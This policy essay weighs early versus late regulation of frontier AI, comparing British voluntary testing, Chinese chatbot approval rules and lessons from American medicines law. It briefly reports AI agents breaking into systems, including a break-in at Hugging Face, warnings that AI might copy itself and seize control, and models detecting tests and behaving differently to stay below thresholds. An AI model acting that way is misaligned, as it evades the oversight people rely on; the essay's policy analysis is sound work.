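After that summer's break-ins by AI agents, Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law. At the Labour Party conference in September, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence because its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer quoted by Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, thought Narayan overstated the law. Copyright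 owners can sue a developer that copies their work, but that is not a ban on training. Britain's copyright law also does not restrain a dangerous model that a company trains in California.

On October 19, the British government proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that is the country's nearest thing to a frontier AI law. If an energy company relied on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions. Smith objects that the government proposed such broad powers late in the bill's passage, leaving little time for scrutiny. Much of the detail would come later, in secondary legislation and after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI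 cyber threats*.

The government has said it wants the bill and the rules around it to address loss of control (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). But a power that depends on who a company's customers are would probably not cover a model the company uses only for its own AI research.

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of any power to halt a release and too little control over how companies use models internally. On November 30 Burnham said that humans must always stay in control of AI. He pledged to seek an international "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Six days later, more than 28 months after the original promise,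 his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a frontier AI law and compulsory testing before release.

### Whether a law would cost Britain its access

Reynolds argued that no single country could pass such a law because companies might respond by keeping their best models out of Britain. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

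Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. The EU has an AI Act and Britain doesn't, but the gap is only four percentage points, and the Act can't account for all of it because Europe also has strict privacy and competition rules. However, Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so companies would lose less by leaving, and a compulsory test before release is a heavier requirement than most of the EU's.

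The American export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that avoiding legislation doesn't make access secure, either. A committee of MPs has warned that Britain may be unable to count on its allies for technology, according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026).

China has acted on its own to require approval before a chatbot's public launch. But it had much less to lose by acting alone, because it has its own AI developers and keeps many foreign internet services out.

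### How China wrote rules so quickly

The Chinese rules of November 2022 cover "deep synthesis", the use of AI to create or alter text, images, sound or video. Providers have to verify users' identities and label content that could mislead the public, and anyone editing a real person's face or voice needs that person's consent. The definition included deepfakes, an obvious target, as well as programs that generate text and hold conversations. When ChatGPT appeared five days later, China already had rules that fitted it, unlike the EU, whose draft law sorted AI by intended purpose.

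The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, followed with draft rules on generative AI in April 2023. It took public comments for a month, and in July it and six other agencies issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The rules took effect on August 15, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. That was 126 days after the draft appeared, about as long as METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, now takes to double.

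Part of this speed came from China's political system. The agencies issued the measures under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy, so they needed no vote in a legislature, and they faced no opposition party. They also saved time by reusing a register of algorithms that they had set up in 2022 for services such as news feeds, an approach that democracies can copy. Calling the measures "interim" helped too, because officials could publish imperfect rules and fix them later.

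### What the final version softened

The April draft would have been very hard to obey. It required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model can guarantee. The final measures call for providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy. The draft also made providers responsible for the legality of all their training data and gave them three months to retrain a model after it produced forbidden content. The final text still requires providers to use lawful data sources and correct such failures, but it drops the three-month deadline. The agencies also removed a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and relied on the penalties in existing laws.

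The most important change in the final measures was to exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption spares ordinary research, but it also covers companies that use AI internally to build better AI, the practice that worries the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*.

The agencies did not soften the political requirements. Generated content must still uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to overthrow the socialist system or harm national unity.

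### How a chatbot gets approved

In China, services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The company tests its model and training data, then sends the results to the provincial office of the internet regulator, along with documents such as its blocked keywords and test questions. Officials review the file and try out the model, and then the national regulator makes its own check. The process is officially a filing, but it works much like a licence because the company can't launch until it is complete. Apps built on an approved model go through a simpler registration.

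A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the tests. It lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, breaches of privacy and theft of trade secrets. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a second set that it should. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics.

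These pass marks suit a regulator that worries about a chatbot's typical answers. They would be far too lenient for catastrophic risks, since a model that answered 5% of forbidden questions would pass, and one good answer about making a pathogen could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Loss of human control isn't among the 31 risks.

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. It slowed companies at first. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August. The industry shows little sign of lasting damage, though, since Chinese developers now make the best open models.

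### Loss of control in Chinese policy

Chinese officials have paid more attention to long-run risks since then, mostly through non-binding guidance such as the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024. The framework warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and covered the misuse of AI to make weapons in more detail. The framework sets no level of capability at which a developer must stop.

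The binding rules added since then have mostly concerned other things. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's hidden data. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks but gives frontier developers no specific duties. China has also been slow to write a comprehensive AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, listed one among its planned bills in 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with a vaguer plan to advance legislation on AI.

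### Three kinds of speed

A government can be quick to build expertise, issue binding rules or address long-run safety, yet slow to do the others. Britain quickly built expertise and took loss of control seriously from the start, but it has no binding rules for frontier developers. China quickly issued binding rules, but they covered risks other than loss of control. Both governments moved fastest where they met little resistance, since AISI's tests were voluntary and China's rules extended controls over online speech that it had enforced for years. Neither case shows that a government can quickly impose burdensome limits on frontier AI for the sake of long-run safety.

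Britain's approach depends on the goodwill of a few foreign companies, which may stop cooperating when testers find something expensive to fix. Its advantage is that ministers can learn about a danger before they decide what to do about it, though this knowledge is useful only if they act on it.

China's regulator can block a launch, which AISI can't, but it also uses that power to censor. Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, for example. The regulator publishes the names of approved services but not their assessments, and Chinese journalists and campaigners have little freedom to criticise its decisions. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much of the testing makes models safer and how much enforces political censorship.

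The Chinese approval process also covers services within mainland China, but not Chinese open models that people download and run abroad. The British committee worries about these models because they are easy to adopt and hard to control once released, and AISI has no power to stop them either.

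## When to regulate: the costs of acting early and of acting late

Britain studied frontier AI before deciding whether to regulate it, while China issued chatbot rules within months and called them interim. A government that waits may let a serious harm happen first, but hurrying may leave it stuck with the wrong rule. People argued about this choice long before ChatGPT, and some of the best evidence comes from American medicines law.

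### Two dilemmas

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but they could not have foreseen the problems of air pollution and leaded petrol. Later generations could see the damage but had come to depend on cars.

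*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Collingridge worried mainly that late control would be expensive. The evidence dilemma also includes the damage done while policymakers wait, which matters most when it is irreversible.

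The same report shows how quickly evidence goes out of date. It covers research published before December 2025 and concludes that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. Five months after the report appeared, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. People regained control, so the conclusion may have been right, but an annual report can't keep policymakers informed of such changes. Three of its writers, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, had already made this point in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, when they published an update between editions.

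Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct, because he thought better forecasting would not solve his dilemma. A network of many small power stations, for example, is easier to change than a few huge ones. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of what might go wrong. In 1908, nobody could have said how much to spend on monitoring exhaust fumes. The criticism is fair, but a rough idea of the possible harm is often enough. We can tell without a detailed forecast that an AI model anyone can download is harder to correct than one its developer can switch off.

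### The case for waiting

In *The Value of Waiting* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute defends delay with an idea from finance. A "real option" is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. An oil company with a lease can drill today or wait to see whether the price rises, and the ability to wait is worth money. A government deciding whether to regulate AI has a similar option. If it passes a law now, it gives up the chance to write a better one when it knows more. Rinehart adds that AI would still be subject to law in the meantime, because the American government already has more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents, as well as powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

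Early rules can also aim at the wrong thing, as the EU found when ChatGPT didn't fit its 2021 draft. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* warns that a single rule for all AI would be too strict for video games and too lenient for critical infrastructure. It also compares a licence to a moat, because it protects companies that already have one from new competitors. These objections apply to particular kinds of rules, not to acting soon. It also argues that letting AI companies write their own rules would repeat the mistake made with online platforms.

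The option argument also has conditions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about when companies should adopt AI, repeats a warning that waiting counts as a real option only if there is a credible right to act later and a limit to the possible losses. Congress's record on social media casts doubt on the first condition, and extinction would violate the second.

Option value can even support restricting a technology. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision is irreversible and its effects are uncertain, keeping the ability to choose differently later has value (*Metis AI*, 2026). Their idea came from environmental economics, where the irreversible step might be flooding a valley for a dam. Releasing an AI model for anyone to download is also irreversible. Lawmakers can repeal a bad law, though this is often difficult once companies have adapted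 to it. Option value therefore favours delaying whichever would be harder to undo, the law or the technology.

### The case for acting early

Besides irreversible harm, the main argument for early rules is that regulation gets politically harder with time. The legal scholar Edward Parson points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that a new technology's benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across everyone. Those who benefit therefore have more reason to organise. Parson also describes fisheries research which found that political pressure leads officials to interpret uncertainty optimistically and allow too much fishing. If the same happens with AI, officials will tend to treat weak evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

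However, Parson's review of several decades of risk regulation is more encouraging than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. Governments did eventually clean up car emissions, though only after letting millions of polluting cars onto the road. They succeeded most often when they already understood how a technology caused harm, even if the technology was new. Regulating late also worked only because the environment could recover. Accidents in civil aviation and nuclear power were harder to recover from, so engineers built in several layers of protection, and strict safety rules met little political opposition.

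AI does not fit the pattern of these successes well. Parson lists it among the technologies that are hard to define and therefore hard to regulate. Nobody has experience with a machine that permanently escapes human control. AI also changes quickly, which makes it harder for a late law to catch up.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new technology is dangerous. If it is, it will do harm worth 100 unless the government adopts rules that cost 10. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 20, so acting now for 10 is better. But the government could also wait until it knows whether the danger is real and pay for rules only if it needs them. The risk is that a real harm strikes first, with probability q. Waiting then has an expected cost of

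0.2 × [100q + 10(1 − q)]

The first term in the brackets applies if the harm occurs before the rules are in place, and the second applies if the rules are in place first.

| Chance that a real harm strikes first (q) | Acting now | Waiting, if the harm is 100 | Waiting, if the harm is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.8 | 21.8 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 12.8 | 120.8 |

Waiting is the better choice if q is below about 44% for a harm of 100, or below about 4% for a harm of 1,000. Two people can therefore agree on how likely the danger is and what the rules would cost, yet disagree about when to act. Someone who expects dangerous AI to give clear warning signs will have a low q, and someone who expects a sudden intelligence explosion will have a high one.

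It also matters whether people can undo the harm. Suppose the harm is 100, but society can repair four fifths of it afterwards. If the harm strikes before there are rules, it costs 20, and the rules that follow cost another 10. Waiting then has an expected cost of 2 + 4q, which is at most 6, so it beats acting now however high q is. By contrast, putting a large enough number on the harm of extinction would justify almost any rule against almost any imagined danger. The calculation is only useful if there is some reason to believe the 20%.

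The example also assumes that early rules work. Suppose instead that they have a 50% chance of working, the harm is 1,000 and q is 0.1. If the government can never revise its rules, acting now has an expected cost of 110, about five times as much as waiting. If it can replace faulty rules for another 10 once it learns the truth, that cost falls to 20.9, slightly less than waiting. Under these assumptions, being able to fix the rules matters much more than when the government first acts.

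### Whether waiting teaches anything

Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime, and economists reach different conclusions depending on how they think learning happens. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that people learn as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Suppose the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and that it would take five years on average to appear. After five years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%. Because some industries could not give up the technology after a disaster, society should adopt it slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows.

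Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a faster-improving technology can justify slower adoption if the possible damage is large. In their model, damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the future, so there is less to lose from a short delay.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only by using AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each. Adopting it now has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period. But if using it reveals whether it is harmful, there is a 70% chance of a safe gain of 1 in the second period, and otherwise society can stop. Ignoring discounting, the total is an expected gain of 0.5, so society should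 adopt AI quickly to learn whether it is harmful. If society can't stop, there is also a 30% chance of a net loss of 3 in the second period, which makes the total an expected loss of 0.4. Gans finds that limited early use can still be worthwhile in some irreversible cases.

Both kinds of learning happen with AI, since researchers can test a system in a laboratory but some problems appear only when millions of people use it. Neither Gans's model nor Acemoglu and Lensman's fits loss of control very well. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation and job losses. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, years without disaster are reassuring, but they would be less so if each year brought a much more capable system, because a decade of safe use of weak systems is little evidence that strong ones are safe.

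In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far a company can scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator changes as evidence arrives. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or exactly what it wants. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is the only one a regulator would always have reason to stick to later. The recommendation is attractive for AI because it lets a regulator adjust the pace of development without having to stop it. But the model has one company and one regulator, with no foreign rivals. Policymakers would also have to decide what to limit, and computing power is an imperfect measure of what an AI system can do.

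### American medicines law

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and the company had checked the flavour but not the safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. American law did not require safety tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

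A bill to strengthen the law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. This case supports acting early, because the danger was easy to test for and the bill was ready years before the poisonings. Acting late did terrible harm, but inspectors limited it by recovering most of the elixir.

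Because the 1938 Act imposed a general duty to demonstrate safety, it later helped against a danger that legislators had not foreseen. Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 or more babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, repeatedly refused to approve it because the company had not shown that it was safe. The drug never went on general sale in the United States, although the company gave samples to doctors, and the FDA later identified 17 affected American births.

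Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 by ending automatic approval for drugs the FDA didn't object to in time and by requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. Ending automatic approval was a sensible response to the near miss, but proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating high prices and worthless medicines since 1959, and the scandal gave Congress a reason to pass his bill. A disaster can therefore help pass a law that may not prevent another one.

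In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of the 1962 amendments. American companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman's model predicted that without the amendments the number would have stayed near 41. He concluded that patients had lost much more from having fewer new drugs than they had gained by avoiding useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on medicines.

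Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, so the amendments could not explain all of the decline. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen threefold anyway, the stricter rules roughly halved it, which is a large effect but much smaller than the total fall. FDA officials also argued that the number of *important* new drugs had hardly changed. The agency later reviewed about 3,400 products it had approved between 1938 and 1962 and found that about 30% of them did not work as claimed, so the waste that Peltzman considered small may have been substantial.

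Peltzman probably exaggerated the loss, but he was right to count it. Medicines regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because a death caused by a drug they approved may end their careers, while newspapers don't report the deaths of patients whose treatment was never developed. AI policymakers may, for now, be biased towards too little caution, because hundreds of millions of people enjoy the benefits of AI while its worst harms remain hypothetical.

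Medicines are also easier to test than AI systems. Researchers can give a drug to a few hundred volunteers and stop the trial if they become ill. No comparable trial could safely show whether an AI system would seize power if it had the chance.

### Soft law

Soft law, such as a voluntary code, works best when someone other than a court can punish those who ignore it. For example, leading scientific journals publish stem cell research only if it followed agreed standards. Marchant considers this a powerful incentive because researchers need to publish.

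Marchant wrote for the Carnegie Council that he and a colleague had collected 634 examples of soft law for AI, and that about two thirds had no public mechanism for making sure they were followed. He expects soft law to struggle most when following it would reduce profits, and slowing frontier AI development would reduce them. Voluntary standards can still lead to binding ones, since courts may hold a company liable for ignoring what has become normal practice, and insurers may refuse to cover such a company.

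### Expiry dates

Legislators can write an end date into a law so that it lapses unless they renew it. This makes them reconsider the law even if its supporters would rather not. In 1992, partly in response to complaints about slow drug approval, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and spend the money on more reviewers. The law expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it each time. Reviews have become much faster. But the FDA negotiates the terms with industry before every renewal, so the companies get a regular chance to influence an agency that depends on their money.

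Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that if a treaty limiting AI had an expiry date, developers could spend its last months preparing for a burst of development. Lobbyists could also organise their campaigns around the date. Finke still recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for continuing safely. With a fixed period, companies know when a restriction will end but not how dangerous AI will be by then, while with a limit based on risk, they know how much danger is allowed but not when the restriction will end. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats this as a general trade-off, in which each rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain.

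### Delegated updating

A legislature can set the aim of a law and let experts or officials change the details, much as the National Institutes of Health revised its recombinant DNA guidelines. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, worked in a similar way. It originally required rich countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Member governments could tighten the timetable for chemicals the treaty already covered without each country ratifying the change. As the science became clearer and companies found substitutes, the governments agreed to phase out CFCs almost completely in rich countries by 1996.

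The shortcut did not apply to new chemicals, which required a formal amendment. The EU's AI Act has the same weakness, since the Commission can move the compute threshold but can't add new areas of high-risk use. Parson would delegate more, even though this reduces democratic control. He thinks governments will have to regulate risky technologies before they fully understand them, and must then be able to tighten or loosen the rules. But the power to change rules quickly would also let officials weaken them quickly when an industry complains.

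### Duties triggered by measured capabilities

Under an "if-then" rule, a duty begins when tests show that a model can do something dangerous. For instance, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer might have to secure it against theft and block certain requests before releasing it. This kind of trigger depends on what the model can do, unlike a compute threshold. It also lets people agree on how to respond to a danger even if they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

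Companies have already voluntarily used if-then rules, which are meant to prompt action before anyone has proved harm. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. There is still little evidence about how much these safeguards reduce the risk.

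These rules work only if the tests are reliable, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves differently in a test could stay below a threshold it would otherwise cross. Companies also choose their own thresholds, and Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders have no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. A law could assign this check to an independent tester, but the tester would need access to models before release, and probably before companies use them internally.

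### Mandatory disclosure

A disclosure law makes companies tell the public or a regulator what they are doing without requiring them to stop. After a chemical leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the US Congress required factories to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The law set no limits on the releases, but the reported amounts fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Some of that fall came from other laws and from changes in how companies estimated their releases. Still, publicity seems to have embarrassed some companies into polluting less.

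California's SB 53 applies a similar approach to frontier AI. Disclosure should appeal to people who want to wait before regulating, because waiting is much more useful if the government learns in the meantime. Rinehart argues that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, though he opposes rushed state laws. Detecting a dangerous model inside a private company is difficult unless the company has to report it or give outsiders access.

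Disclosure can fail because companies measure and report their own behaviour, and because nobody has to act on what they report. In the worked example, disclosure makes waiting more likely to reveal the truth but does not by itself lower q, the chance that a real harm strikes first. A government that relies on disclosure needs the power to stop a release or a training run when the reports are alarming, and must be able to use it faster than it usually passes laws.
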